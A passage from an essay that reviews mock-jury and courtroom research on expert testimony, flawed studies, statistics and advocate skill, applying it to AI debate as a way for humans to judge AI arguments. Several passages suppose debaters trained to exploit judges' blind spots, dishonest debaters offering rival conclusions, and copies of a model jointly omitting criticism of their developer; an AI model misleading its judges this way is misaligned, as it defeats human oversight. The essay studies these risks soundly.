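Scobie reports that Eastwood and Caldwell found a similar effect in a 2015 experiment in which a prosecution expert overstated the value of matching hairs. Half of the participants who heard only that expert convicted, compared with 21% of those who also heard a defence expert explain the limits of hair comparison. This experiment also lacked a version with sound forensic evidence.

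In a 2015 experiment by Jones and Kovera, a defence expert described either sound or flawed research on whether stress makes eyewitnesses less accurate. In the flawed version, the researchers running the line-ups knew which witnesses had been under stress and could have influenced them. An opposing expert explained this problem, with or without a written flow chart of how such an experiment should work. With the chart, 71% of participants could tell whether the research was valid. In the other groups, between 49% and 58% could, which is not much better than guessing. But the better understanding in the chart group did not affect their verdicts. If the judges in debate training, human or AI, behaved the same way, training would suffer, because the debaters learn from the verdict, whatever the judge understood.

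Opposing experts have also helped jurors evaluate eyewitnesses. In *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking*, Penrod and Cutler (1989) showed mock jurors videotaped trials that varied the conditions of the crime and the identification. Without expert testimony, jurors paid little attention to these conditions and relied on how confident the witness sounded, which is only weakly related to accuracy. A defence expert made jurors somewhat more sensitive to the conditions. Opposing experts increased jurors' sensitivity the most, but also increased their scepticism the most.

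The different results may come from what jurors had to do with the expert's advice. Jurors who are told that a disguise makes faces harder to recognise can check whether the robber wore one, but those who are told that a study needed counterbalancing have to judge an unfamiliar procedure they have only heard about. Nobody has compared these tasks directly, but the difference is similar to the one between an AI debate that ends in a quotation and one that ends in a technical argument the judge cannot follow.

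Real jurors can also discuss the testimony with each other. In a 2012 study that Scobie also reviews, Goodman-Delahunty and Wakabayashi recorded mock juries discussing contradictory expert testimony on bomb residue. The jurors argued about both experts' theories without being confused by the conflict, and they made fewer mistakes about the evidence after discussing it. These experts disagreed about what the residue meant, though, and neither used an unsound method.

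### What jurors fall back on

When jurors can't evaluate an expert's argument, they may rely on their impression of the expert instead. In 1996, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel showed mock jurors a civil trial in which experts disagreed about whether a chemical had made someone ill. The researchers varied the credentials of the injured person's expert and the difficulty of the testimony. Better credentials made the expert more persuasive when the testimony was hard to follow, but had little effect when it was simple.

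*The "Hired Gun" Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) examined how an expert's pay and experience as a witness affect jurors. Jurors neither liked nor believed experts who earned high fees and testified often. Again, this happened mainly when the testimony was complex. Jurors seemed to take the high fees and frequent testimony together as a sign that the expert's opinion was for sale, although a long record in court could also be a sign of competence.

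*Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* notes that the court's acceptance of someone as an expert can persuade jurors, but can also make them feel inferior or suspect that the expert is a hired gun. Jurors may also respond to cues that have nothing to do with expertise. The Jury Expert describes an experiment on a price-fixing case in which Schuller and colleagues varied the difficulty of the testimony and the expert's gender. Its account treats gender as a shortcut people may use when they cannot work through the testimony.

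Some of these shortcuts are reasonable. A juror who knows nothing about toxicology may do better by trusting the more qualified toxicologist than by guessing. But both sides can usually afford an expert with impressive credentials, which then give the juror little reason to prefer either one. Whether an expert was paid is no better a guide, because both sides normally pay their experts.

### How being hired changes an expert's opinion

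Jurors are right to suspect that the hiring side affects what experts conclude. In actual trials this is hard to measure, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, got around this by deciding at random which side each expert would believe had hired them. (Psychologists call the resulting bias adversarial allegiance.)

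The researchers gave experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training on two standard tools for predicting whether sex offenders will reoffend. The experts returned some weeks later for what they thought was a real consultation. Each met someone presented as a prosecution or defence lawyer, who made slightly slanted but realistic remarks and hinted at more paid work. Then 108 experts scored the same four offenders from the same files. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that they received $400 each.

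Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a typical prosecution expert would have rated the offender as more dangerous than about 80% of the defence experts did. The gap was larger on the tool that left more room for personal judgement. Being hired by one side also meant hearing a lawyer's remarks and having the prospect of future work, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered most.

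The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert showed the bias. Those who did were probably sincere. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that even after the researchers sent participants their scores to compare with the others', they tended to think other people were the biased ones. A juror looking for signs of dishonesty may therefore find none in an expert whose opinion has shifted.

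Experts also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. None would do the reverse. Most (140) would accept a case from either side or from the court, so self-selection can explain only part of the disagreement between experts.

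Allegiance can also affect what an expert emphasises without changing the conclusion. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess a child's allegation of sexual abuse. Participants working for the defence rated the allegation about as credible as those working for the child's side did, but they put more weight on the evidence against it. Half of the participants had to use a table to compare every piece of evidence with several explanations, but this made no significant difference to their ratings or to the evidence they stressed. In the terms used earlier for AI debaters, such experts may be sincere but not fully candid.

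The bias seems more likely to appear when the evidence is unclear. Otzipka and Volbert cite a study by McAuliff and Arter that found allegiance among experts reviewing interviews with children in suspected abuse cases, particularly when the interview had no glaring problem. The study's abstract concludes that allegiance may be more likely when the evidence is "not blatantly flawed", although the Palo Alto University page that reproduces it has the misleading headline *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*. Two competent experts could therefore move further apart on a question the evidence doesn't settle, when jurors most need to know how uncertain the answer is.

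In an AI debate, the protocol openly assigns each debater a side. Debaters may be more partisan than any hired expert, but the judge knows this from the start and does not have to work out which of them is impartial.

### The novice and the two experts

Brewer (1998), in the law review article *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process*, argued that jurors and trial judges without scientific training often have no good reason to believe one expert over another. They cannot follow the science well enough to check it, and a confident manner is a poor guide to the truth. Credentials help only if the novice knows which ones matter, which itself requires some knowledge of the field, and even then both experts may have good credentials. Brewer concluded that verdicts reached in this way are arbitrary, and that anyone with legal authority to decide a scientific dispute should understand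 the science.

Goldman (2001) was less pessimistic. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between experts. Most of these would not distinguish between the experts if both were copies of one AI model.

| Goldman's kind of evidence | Two human experts | Two copies of one AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments they make | One may answer objections better, through knowledge or through skill | Still differ, with skill roughly equal |
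| Agreement from other experts | Useful if the others judged independently | Further copies add almost nothing, but outside sources can help |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Useful if they differ | The same for both |
| Interests and biases | Useful if one has more reason to mislead | Opposed within the debate, but any other bias is shared |
| Track records | Useful if one has been right more often | The same for both |

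Goldman thought a novice could learn something from an argument without understanding all of it. If one expert keeps raising objections that the other can't answer, the novice has some reason to think the first knows more. Goldman warned that a polished speaker can create the same impression. When two copies of one model debate, they are about equally polished, so if one struggles to answer, the reason may be the position it is defending. But that position could be hard to defend because it is false or only because it sounds implausible to the judge.

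Agreement among experts adds evidence only if their opinions are at least partly independent. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, so their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. The same is true of copies of an AI model that always give the same answer. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions with two possible answers. If ten independent advisers that accurate all agreed, the odds in favour of their answer would go from even to about a million to one. If ten copies of the model agreed, the odds would go to only four to one. Agreement among models from different developers would be somewhat more informative, but those models may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. A debater who can quote human experts, as in the COVID-19 experiment, adds a different kind of evidence.

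Credentials and track records are still useful with AI debaters. A judge can use a model's test results to decide how seriously to take the debate, and results on checkable questions to see how often the honest side wins under a given protocol, but neither helps the judge decide which copy to believe. The lack of such differences between copies also has an advantage, since a judge can't favour one for its fee, its gender or the number of times it has testified. Judges may switch to other shortcuts, such as jargon and length, which swayed people in the detective-story experiment.

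The debaters' opposed interests protect the judge only against biases that favour one side of the debate. If the developer has trained the model to avoid criticising the developer's products, both copies may leave out the same criticism. Two human experts from rival institutions would be more likely to expose such an omission.

Track records also depend on somebody finding out who was right. Goldman observed that a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. With the hospital's ventilator, people may later learn whether the younger patient survived, but not whether being younger should have counted. Even two human advisers with long careers would therefore have no record on that question for a novice to compare.

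## What non-experts understand of technical evidence and legal instructions

How much jurors can learn from an opposing expert depends partly on what they notice without one. Psychologists have tested what jurors notice on their own by comparing their reactions to sound and flawed versions of a study.

### Which flaws jurors notice

In a 2009 experiment, McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez used a sexual harassment case much like Levett and Kovera's, again with an expert who had studied men's reactions to sexualised advertisements. In the sound version of the expert's study, a woman interviewed each man without knowing whether he had seen sexualised or ordinary advertisements. A second version had no control group. A third had a confound, a difference between the groups other than the advertisements. One woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and another interviewed the rest,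 so the men might have been reacting to the interviewer. In the last version, the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, and her expectations could have influenced the results.

In *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013), jurors rated the expert and the study they heard about lower only when that study had no control group. The confound and the interviewer's knowledge made no clear difference to their ratings, and none of the flaws changed their verdicts. Austin notes that the two flaws jurors missed are common in real research.

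McAuliff and Duckworth found the same pattern in *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), which used a child abuse trial and 223 people eligible for jury service. The defence expert had tested whether misleading questions distorted children's memories of a medical check-up. In the confounded version, the misleading questions were all about minor details, such as how the room looked, while the neutral questions were all about what happened in the check-up, so any difference in the children's accuracy could arise simply because they remember minor details less well.

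When McAuliff and Duckworth checked what jurors remembered, 86% of those who read the confounded version correctly reported this difference between the questions. In another version, the interviewer knew what the researchers expected to find, and 90% of jurors correctly reported that. Yet neither group rated the study significantly lower than jurors who read the sound version. Either the jurors remembered these facts without recognising them as flaws, or the effect on their ratings was too small for the experiment to detect.

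Non-experts can miss even a flaw as basic as a missing control group. In a 2008 experiment by McAuliff and Kovera, only jurors who enjoy effortful thinking trusted a study less when it lacked one. In *Juries Judging Science* (2025), Hans cites a national survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group.

*How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot et al., 2026) tested other signs of quality. Participants read criminal cases, each with a summary of research suggesting that the suspect might be innocent. Both laypeople and people with doctorates trusted a study of about 1,000 participants more than a study of about 10. Only those with doctorates put more trust in replications and in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. But the quality of the research did not affect how guilty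 either group thought the suspect was, although stronger evidence of innocence should have made them doubt the suspect's guilt more. The cases were brief and nobody argued either side, so real jurors might make more use of the differences in quality they notice.

### Whether trial judges do better

Jurors may also assume that someone has already checked the science, which the trial judge is supposed to do. Austin cites an experiment by Schweitzer and Saks in which mock jurors were less critical of scientific evidence when they encountered it in a trial than elsewhere.

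In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000), Kovera and McAuliff asked Florida trial judges whether they would admit the advertising study. About 17% would admit the sound version, 11% the version with no control group, 17% the confounded version and 24% the version with an unblinded interviewer. These differences were not statistically significant, and they don't suggest that the judges were screening out the flawed versions. Judges with some scientific training rated the sound study higher than untrained judges did, and the confounded study lower. So training in research methods seems to give judges some help that legal training does not.

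Most trial judges have had little useful training in science. Hans reports that only about 7% of federal judges majored in science or technology. In a national survey of state trial judges, 91% thought screening scientific evidence was a proper part of their job, but only 52% felt their education had prepared them for it. About 4% showed a sufficient understanding of error rates, one of the factors the Supreme Court told them to consider.

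In one experiment, lawyers didn't make up for this by objecting to bad studies in particular. Whatever the quality of the research, 95% said they would ask the trial judge to exclude the opposing expert. The Association for Psychological Science article adds that they questioned the validity of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. Austin gave 95 lawyers a case that depended on an intelligence test. They rated the test lower when it was unreliable, meaning it didn't measure consistently, but they didn't write cross-examination questions that would have exposed the problem to a jury.

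### When the expert admits the flaw

Suppose a lawyer does ask the right questions. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert tested this in 1999 with research that might not have measured what the expert said it measured. Cross-examination about the research methods did not help mock jurors tell good studies from bad ones. Austin and Kovera later had more success with a longer cross-examination about a missing control group. Students who heard it rated the sound study as more valid than the flawed one, whereas students who heard only an attack on the expert's credentials rated both highly. (Austin's account is not quite consistent on this last point, and also suggests that the students partly noticed the missing group without help.)

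That left open whether cross-examination could teach jurors about a flaw they rarely notice. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes a 2019 experiment by Chorn and Kovera with 192 mock jurors. In the flawed version, a psychologist who had tested a child's intelligence admitted under cross-examination that she had tested only children whom school officials thought might need remedial classes, and that this expectation could have made the result invalid. In the sound version, she explained that she had tested every pupil without knowing what to expect. The jurors still didn't distinguish between the two tests, whether a lawyer or the trial judge asked the questions. Chorn and Kovera struggled to think what else a cross-examination could have included.

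Jurors may do better when the bias is easier to picture. Scurich and Thompson (2019), in *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations*, studied jurors at a county courthouse who considered a case involving a bite mark. According to Knowt's *Study Notes*, a student summary of the experiment, jurors trusted the expert less after the expert admitted seeing irrelevant information that could have biased the comparison. Questions about bias did little to damage the credibility of an expert who had avoided such information. It is easier to imagine a dentist seeing a match after hearing that the police have caught the biter than to imagine how an examiner's expectations affect an intelligence score.

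Cross-examination can also reduce trust in an expert who has done nothing wrong. In a 1990 experiment by Kassin, Williams and Saunders, which Austin describes, a lawyer asked a psychologist a question that attacked their credibility. Participants then trusted the psychologist less, even if the psychologist denied the accusation or the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection.

### One chance in a thousand

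Numbers cause a different kind of misunderstanding. Suppose a burglar cuts a hand on a window and leaves blood. The defendant's DNA matches it, and an expert testifies that one person in 1,000 would match by chance, a figure known as the random-match probability. A juror may conclude there is only a 0.1% chance that the defendant is innocent. Hans calls this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

The expert's figure is the chance of a match if the blood came from somebody else. The juror needs to know the chance that the blood came from somebody else, given that there was a match. Suppose the burglar could have been any of 10,001 adults in the town, including the defendant, and no other evidence points to anyone. The burglar matches, and so will about 10 of the other 10,000 adults. The defendant is therefore one of about 11 people who match, and the chance that the blood is the defendant's is

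1 / 11 ≈ 9%.

The chance that it is someone else's is about 91%, which is roughly 900 times the juror's figure.

Doing the same calculation with odds makes it easier to add other evidence. Before the DNA test, the odds that the defendant left the blood were 1 to 10,000. A match is 1,000 times as likely if the blood is the defendant's than if it is someone else's, so the odds become 1,000 to 10,000, or 1 to 10. If security camera footage had already narrowed the suspects to the defendant and 20 other people, the odds would start at 1 to 20 and become 1,000 to 20, or 50 to 1, which is a probability of about 98%. So with the same DNA result, the defendant could be probably innocent or almost certainly the burglar, depending on the other evidence.

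A defence lawyer may make the opposite mistake and argue that the match means nothing because ten other people in town would match too. But the match has raised the probability that the defendant is the source from about 0.01% to 9%.

Laboratory errors also weaken DNA evidence. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match in one test out of 200, the chance that an innocent person appears to match rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%. With the camera evidence, the probability that the blood is the defendant's then falls from 98% to about 89%. Jurors consider such errors to some extent. Hans cites an experiment by Schklar and Diamond in which people's beliefs about laboratory errors and tampering affected how much weight they gave to DNA evidence.

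People find a match more impressive when the expert gives the probability as 0.001 than as 1 in 1,000. Hans suggests they may be overlooking the second number in "1 in 1,000". Hans and two colleagues recommend that experts use tables and other visual aids to prevent such mistakes. An honest AI debater could similarly describe the town and its 11 matching people, so that the judge could check the argument by counting. Counting takes much less background knowledge than seeing what is wrong with a confounded study.

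### What jurors make of the instructions

The trial judge's instructions are meant to tell jurors how to use this evidence. Reifman, Gusick and Ellsworth surveyed people called for jury duty in 1992. According to Austin, jurors did not understand about half of the instructions, and fewer than a third of those who served on criminal cases knew which side had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

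Jurors struggle to understand legal instructions partly because of how they are written. Judges often assemble instructions from sentences in appeal court decisions, which keeps them legally accurate but makes them hard to follow. Elwork, Sales and Alfini improved comprehension by using common, concrete words and shorter sentences, cutting jargon and negatives, and putting the legal ideas in a more logical order. Several other teams have also found that rewriting helps.

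A plainer instruction can teach jurors that the prosecution has the burden of proof, but it can't tell them how much doubt is reasonable. Suppose a juror thinks that convicting an innocent person is *k* times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If the probability of guilt is *p*, the expected harm is *k*(1 − *p*) from convicting and *p* from acquitting, so the juror should convict only when

*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1).

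A juror with *k* at 10 needs to be about 91% sure to convict, and a juror with *k* at 99 needs to be 99% sure. If the blood is certainly the burglar's, and the evidence makes it 98% likely that it is the defendant's, the first juror should convict and the second should acquit. They can understand the evidence and the law equally well and still reach different verdicts, because they disagree about how bad a wrongful conviction is.

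The "reasonable care" standard in the pedestrian's case leaves a similar choice to the jury. A comprehension test could check whether jurors know that a driver can be negligent without meaning harm, but it couldn't score their view of how careful the driver should have been.

Jurors may understand an instruction and still not follow it. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* describes an experiment from the 1950s in which mock jurors learned that a defendant had insurance. Those whom the trial judge told to ignore the insurance awarded more money than those who heard about it without objection. A later meta-analysis found that inadmissible evidence makes convictions more likely even when the defence objects to it. Judges in a debate are also given some unnatural instructions, such as to reject a moving argument once the opponent has refuted one step, and they may find these just as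 hard to follow.

Instructions that explain the evidence itself have a mixed record. Some US courts have used a standard warning about the reliability of eyewitnesses. In one experiment that Austin reviews, jurors who heard the warning before the evidence paid more attention to how well the witness could have seen the crime. Those who heard it afterwards became more doubtful of the witness regardless of visibility. Other experiments with the warning found no improvement in jurors' ability to tell good sightings from bad ones.

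### The case for juries

Hans thinks that juries do a good job in the vast majority of cases, and has much evidence from real trials. The strength of the evidence predicts verdicts better than any other factor researchers have measured. Trial judges and juries usually agree, and they disagree no more often in complex trials than in simple ones. If confusion were leading jurors to many wrong verdicts, they should disagree with judges more often in complex trials.

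This is reassuring about gross errors, but less so about subtle ones. Researchers measure the strength of the evidence by asking the trial judge or the jurors, and judges and jurors tend to miss the same flaws in a study. If everyone in the courtroom finds a confounded study convincing, the verdict will match the apparent strength of the evidence, and the trial judge will probably agree with the verdict.

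Observing real jurors provides better evidence. Diamond and colleagues videotaped jury deliberations in 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors can question witnesses. Of the 257 questions jurors asked experts, only 5.8% were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. During deliberations, the jurors who understood the evidence best tended to help the others and have the most influence.

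Lempert examined 13 complex trials and judged that 11 of the verdicts were highly or moderately defensible. The other two resulted largely from mistakes by lawyers and trial judges. In one, several people were suing over asbestosis, a lung disease, and their expert testified that it gets worse over time. The defence called no witness to explain that its course varies from person to person, so the jurors compensated every plaintiff as if they would all become as ill as the worst affected. The jurors had understood the evidence they heard, but they lacked information that a competent opponent could have supplied.

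Deliberation can help jurors use a criticism that they gave little weight at first. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) had 32 six-person mock juries consider a case about employees' exposure to a substance that two experts had tested on rats. One expert's research was much stronger than the other's. Every jury heard a cross-examination about the experts' credentials, and half also heard the flaws in the weaker research. Jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6.

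| What the cross-examination covered | Stronger expert, before and after deliberation | Weaker expert, before and after deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials only | 4.64 → 4.76 | 4.88 → 4.36 |
| Credentials and research flaws | 4.52 → 5.07 | 4.45 → 3.52 |

Before deliberating, jurors who had heard about the flaws still found the two experts almost equally credible. After deliberating, they rated the experts' credibility about a point and a half apart. This looks like sensitization, because their trust in the stronger expert rose and their trust in the weaker one fell. Testimony from opposing experts, by contrast, has mostly made jurors more sceptical of both sound and flawed research.

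The effect on verdicts is less clear. In Salerno and colleagues' statistical model, deliberation reliably improved individual jurors' verdicts only when the jurors had heard about the flaws. But average scores, which combined each juror's verdict with their confidence in it, rose about the same amount whether or not they had heard about the flaws. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed unanimously on the verdict that the stronger research supported.

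Hans and colleagues also tested mock jurors on DNA evidence before and after they deliberated. Those with less formal education understood less at first and gained the most from the discussion.

### Showing a debate judge why a flaw matters

The theory of debate relies on narrowing a dispute until it reaches a claim the judge can check. In the experiment on children's memories, "the interviewer knew what result the researchers expected" was such a claim, and nine in ten jurors got it right, but they didn't see that it weakened the study. If Alice cites the study and Bob shows only that the interviewer knew this, he may lose the debate even though the judge accepts his point.

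Bob therefore has to explain how the flaw could have produced the result. He might say that an interviewer who expects misled children to make mistakes may prompt them less patiently, or count a hesitant answer as wrong. He has some advantages over a cross-examining lawyer, since he knows the subject, can state the explanation himself instead of drawing it out of a witness, and in many protocols can try again if the judge asks. The flow chart that helped Jones and Kovera's jurors suggests that a better explanation can at least improve understanding. But Chorn and Kovera's expert also explained how the flaw was connected to the result, and this did not sway the jurors.

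Bob may do better to offer a conclusion of his own. Hans describes an experiment by Mitchell and Garrett in which defence experts cancelled out the prosecution's fingerprint evidence when they said that the print was too poor to judge, or that it ruled out the defendant. An expert who discussed methods and pointed out that fingerprint examiners make a substantial number of errors had less effect. But a dishonest debater can offer a rival conclusion just as easily.

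Training could make these blind spots worse. If judges respond to missing control groups and small samples but overlook confounds, a critic trained on their verdicts may learn to complain about sample size even when a confound is the real problem. The opposing debater may learn to cite large, confounded studies. Developers could test for this by giving judges debates about sound and flawed versions of the same study, as the jury researchers did, and by including flaws that people tend to miss. The test works for confounds because people trained in research methods broadly agree that confounds weaken a study. It would be harder to use for questions such as how much care a driver owes to pedestrians, where there is no such agreement.

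## How much the advocate's skill moves the verdict

If judges overlook a flaw until somebody explains it well, the verdict depends partly on who explains it, and the side that is right may have the weaker advocate. Researchers have measured how much lawyers differ in the outcomes they get for clients, and how a debater's persuasiveness affects an AI debate. The court studies cover thousands of real cases, so they are good evidence of how much an advocate can matter. But nobody knows for certain which defendants were guilty, so only the AI experiments can show whether skill helps judges reach the right verdict.

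### Lawyers assigned by chance

A lawyer's win rate is a poor guide to skill. A lawyer who wins 60% of cases may be better than one who wins 40%, or may just attract clients with stronger cases. A win rate can also understate skill, if defendants in the worst trouble pay for the best lawyers. Researchers can adjust for whatever the court records, such as the charge and the defendant's past arrests, but not for how believable the main witness was. Random assignment avoids this problem by giving each lawyer a similar mix of strong and weak cases, so large and lasting differences in results must come from the lawyers.

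In 1993, Philadelphia began sending every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to a public defenders' office. Trial judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compares 3,157 of these defendants from 1994 to 2005. Anderson and Heaton estimate that having a public defender cut the chance of a murder conviction by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62%, and the expected time in prison by 24%.

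Many defendants changed lawyers, which complicates the calculation. Only 59% of those assigned to the public defenders still had one at a later hearing, while 15.5% of the others had acquired one. These changes weren't random, so Anderson and Heaton compared the two groups as the court had first assigned them and then scaled up the difference. For example, 26.2% of the defendants assigned a private lawyer received life sentences, compared with 19.5% of those assigned a public defender, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. The assignment had raised the chance of actually having a public defender by about 44 points, so the estimated effect of having one was

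6.7 / 0.44 ≈ 15 percentage points.

Adjusting for the charges and the defendants' backgrounds brought this to 16 points, which is 62% of 26.2%.

The evidence on murder convictions is weaker. The two groups' conviction rates, 56.5% and 54.3%, were close enough that the difference could be chance. Scaling up that difference gives an effect of 5 points, and adjusting for charges and backgrounds raises it to 11, which is where the 19% figure comes from. That result is statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Still, random assignment changed the findings substantially. When Anderson and Heaton compared defendants by the lawyer they ended up with, as most earlier researchers had done, they found no effect on murder convictions and less than a third of the effect on life sentences.

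The Philadelphia figures compare two systems for providing lawyers, while *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) compares individual lawyers within the public defenders' office in Las Vegas. The office assigned its lawyers to hearing dates before anyone knew which cases would fall on them. Across 11,866 felony cases and 76 lawyers, 39% of defendants went to prison or jail. The rate was 14 percentage points higher for clients of a lawyer at the 10th percentile of ability than for clients of one at the 90th. Some of this gap may be luck, since 76 equally good lawyers with about 156 cases each would still show a gap of about 10 points between those percentiles. But a statistical test ruled out that the lawyers were all equally good.

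In *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) studied 20,895 misdemeanour charges in the Texas county that includes Austin, where the court appoints lawyers from a rotating list. To correct for luck, they moved each lawyer's estimated ability towards the average, and did so more for lawyers who had handled few cases. Replacing a lawyer at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th raised the chance of a dismissal by 6 percentage points. The average dismissal rate was 53%.

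The better lawyers are hard to identify in advance. In Las Vegas, lawyers with about ten years in the office obtained sentences 17% shorter than newcomers, while the rank of their law school made no detectable difference. In Texas, the better lawyers tended to have less experience and were less likely to have attended a top-20 law school. Mikdash and colleagues found that the lawyers' race, experience and education explained only 8% of the variation in ability.

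### What the better lawyers do differently

These differences may have little to do with eloquence. Fewer than 5% of the Las Vegas cases went to trial, so the lawyers there did most of their persuading while negotiating with prosecutors. In Philadelphia, having a public defender made a defendant 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty. Anderson and Heaton suggest that many of these clients pleaded guilty to lesser charges and so avoided a murder conviction and a life sentence. About 80% of defendants were convicted of something, whichever kind of lawyer the court assigned.

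The public defenders must also have lost a smaller share of the cases they took to trial, since more of their clients pleaded guilty but the overall conviction rate was about the same. They may have argued better or been better at choosing which cases to try. These explanations can't be separated using the data, because defendants weren't randomly assigned to go to trial.

Money and time mattered too. The public defenders put two lawyers on every case, along with investigators, and had their own budget for expert witnesses. Appointed lawyers had to ask a trial judge for money to pay experts, and their low fees gave them little financial reason to prepare at length. This resembles Froeb and Kobayashi's coin example, in which the side that can flip more cheaply shows the jury more evidence.

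An AI debater has no prosecutor to bargain with, so the effect of plea negotiations doesn't apply to debate. The effect of investigation does, because a debater has to find the right passage to quote. But two copies of a model with the same sources and computing time would have equal resources, unlike the lawyers in Philadelphia.

Mikdash and colleagues examined why the top tenth of Texas lawyers helped Black defendants more than White ones. These lawyers' advantage over the rest in winning dismissals was 6 to 9 percentage points larger for Black clients. The extra benefit came from dismissals before trial, and the researchers found no sign that it came from filing more motions or being readier to go to trial. It was concentrated in charges that are hard to prove, such as disorderly conduct, where somebody has to judge how bad the behaviour was. They found no clear extra benefit for charges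 with more objective evidence, such as driving with an invalid licence. This pattern is what one would expect if skill mattered more in ambiguous cases generally, but it doesn't establish that, because it concerns the gap between two groups of defendants.

The evidence from jury trials themselves is less reliable. *Slipping Away from Justice* (Shinall, 2010) analysed 320 felony trials in four parts of the United States. The trial judge, the opposing lawyer and the jurors had each rated the lawyers' skill from 1 to 7. When the jurors' average rating of the prosecutor was one point higher, the chance of conviction was 23 to 30 percentage points higher, depending on the statistical method. Their rating of the defence lawyer made no clear difference. Shinall concludes that prosecutors' skill affects verdicts but defence lawyers' skill does not, perhaps because the prosecution has the burden of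 proof.

A simpler explanation is that jurors who found the evidence convincing may have thought better of the person presenting it. The lawyers were also not assigned at random. If the prosecutors' skill had mattered so much, ratings of the same performances by trial judges and opposing lawyers should also have predicted the verdicts, but neither did.

None of the court studies can show whether better lawyers make results more accurate, because a lawyer who wins more dismissals may be winning them for innocent clients, guilty clients, or both.

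### The effect of delivery

Manner is easier to isolate than skill, because an experimenter can keep the evidence the same and change how somebody presents it. Observers of real trials can't do this, and they have found little evidence that manner affects verdicts. Shinall describes a 1986 study in which Linz, Penrod and McDonald had students watch 50 trials and rate the lawyers on qualities such as articulateness and enthusiasm. The ratings didn't significantly predict who won, though 50 trials are too few to detect anything but a large effect. Defence lawyers rated themselves much more highly than the jurors did, while prosecutors' ratings of themselves were close to the jurors'.

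*Likeability and Expert Persuasion* (Younan and Martire, 2021) reports two experiments with 456 people eligible for jury service. A psychologist testified that a convicted murderer would probably be violent again. In one version, the psychologist was a specialist who had interviewed the murderer for 15 hours and used a validated method. In another, the psychologist had no training in assessing risk, relied on a 30-minute interview, and altered the method. The likeable psychologist was modest and answered questions politely, while the dislikeable one was arrogant and complained that questions were redundant. Participants rated how persuasive the testimony was from 0 to 100 and chose between a death sentence and life in prison.

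| Experiment and manner | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First, dislikeable | 47.9 | 72.8 |
| First, likeable | 62.7 | 84.5 |
| Second, dislikeable | 53.2 | 69.1 |
| Second, neutral | 62.8 | 83.5 |
| Second, likeable | 66.9 | 80.6 |

Participants could tell strong evidence from weak, but an unpleasant manner made both less persuasive. In the second experiment, the dislikeable expert with strong evidence was barely more persuasive than the likeable expert with weak evidence. The neutral expert was about as persuasive as the likeable one, so people seem to penalise an unpleasant manner more than they reward a likeable one. This comparison is imperfect, because participants read the neutral expert's main testimony but watched the others on video.

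The expert's manner had no detectable effect on the sentences participants chose, but neither did the quality of the evidence have a reliable effect. In the first experiment, 39% of those who received the strong evidence chose death, compared with 25% of those who received the weak evidence. In the second, 27% and 26% did. Since participants' choices did not reliably depend on the quality of the evidence, the lack of an effect from the expert's manner is not a sign of good judgement.

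Jurors rely heavily on how confident an eyewitness sounds, as Penrod and Cutler found, but an expert may not gain by claiming certainty. Younan and Martire point out that the likeable experts in earlier experiments also admitted more uncertainty, so jurors may have been rewarding modesty as well as warmth. In their own second experiment, participants who thought the expert had stated the opinion clearly, with the necessary qualifications, were slightly more likely to choose the death sentence that the testimony supported. An honest debater may therefore lose less than one might fear by admitting the limits of the evidence, at least if the rest of the answer is clear.

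A written AI debate has no smiles or eye contact, but a debater can still be condescending. If courtesy wins debates, though, both copies of a model should learn it in training, so neither would gain an advantage from it.

### When persuasive debaters make the judge more accurate

Khan and colleagues could test whether persuasion helps judges find the truth, because they knew the answers to their questions about science fiction stories. They held a tournament between 20 AI debaters based on four language models. Some debaters used the most persuasive of several drafts, while others rewrote their arguments after criticism. The model that picked the drafts couldn't read the story, so, like the judge, it had to go by how convincing each argument sounded.

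They rated the debaters on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If debaters A and B have ratings *E*_A and *E*_B, the chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_B − *E*_A)/400)).

A debater rated 100 points above their opponent has a 64% chance of winning, and one rated 200 points above has a 76% chance. Each debater received one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones.

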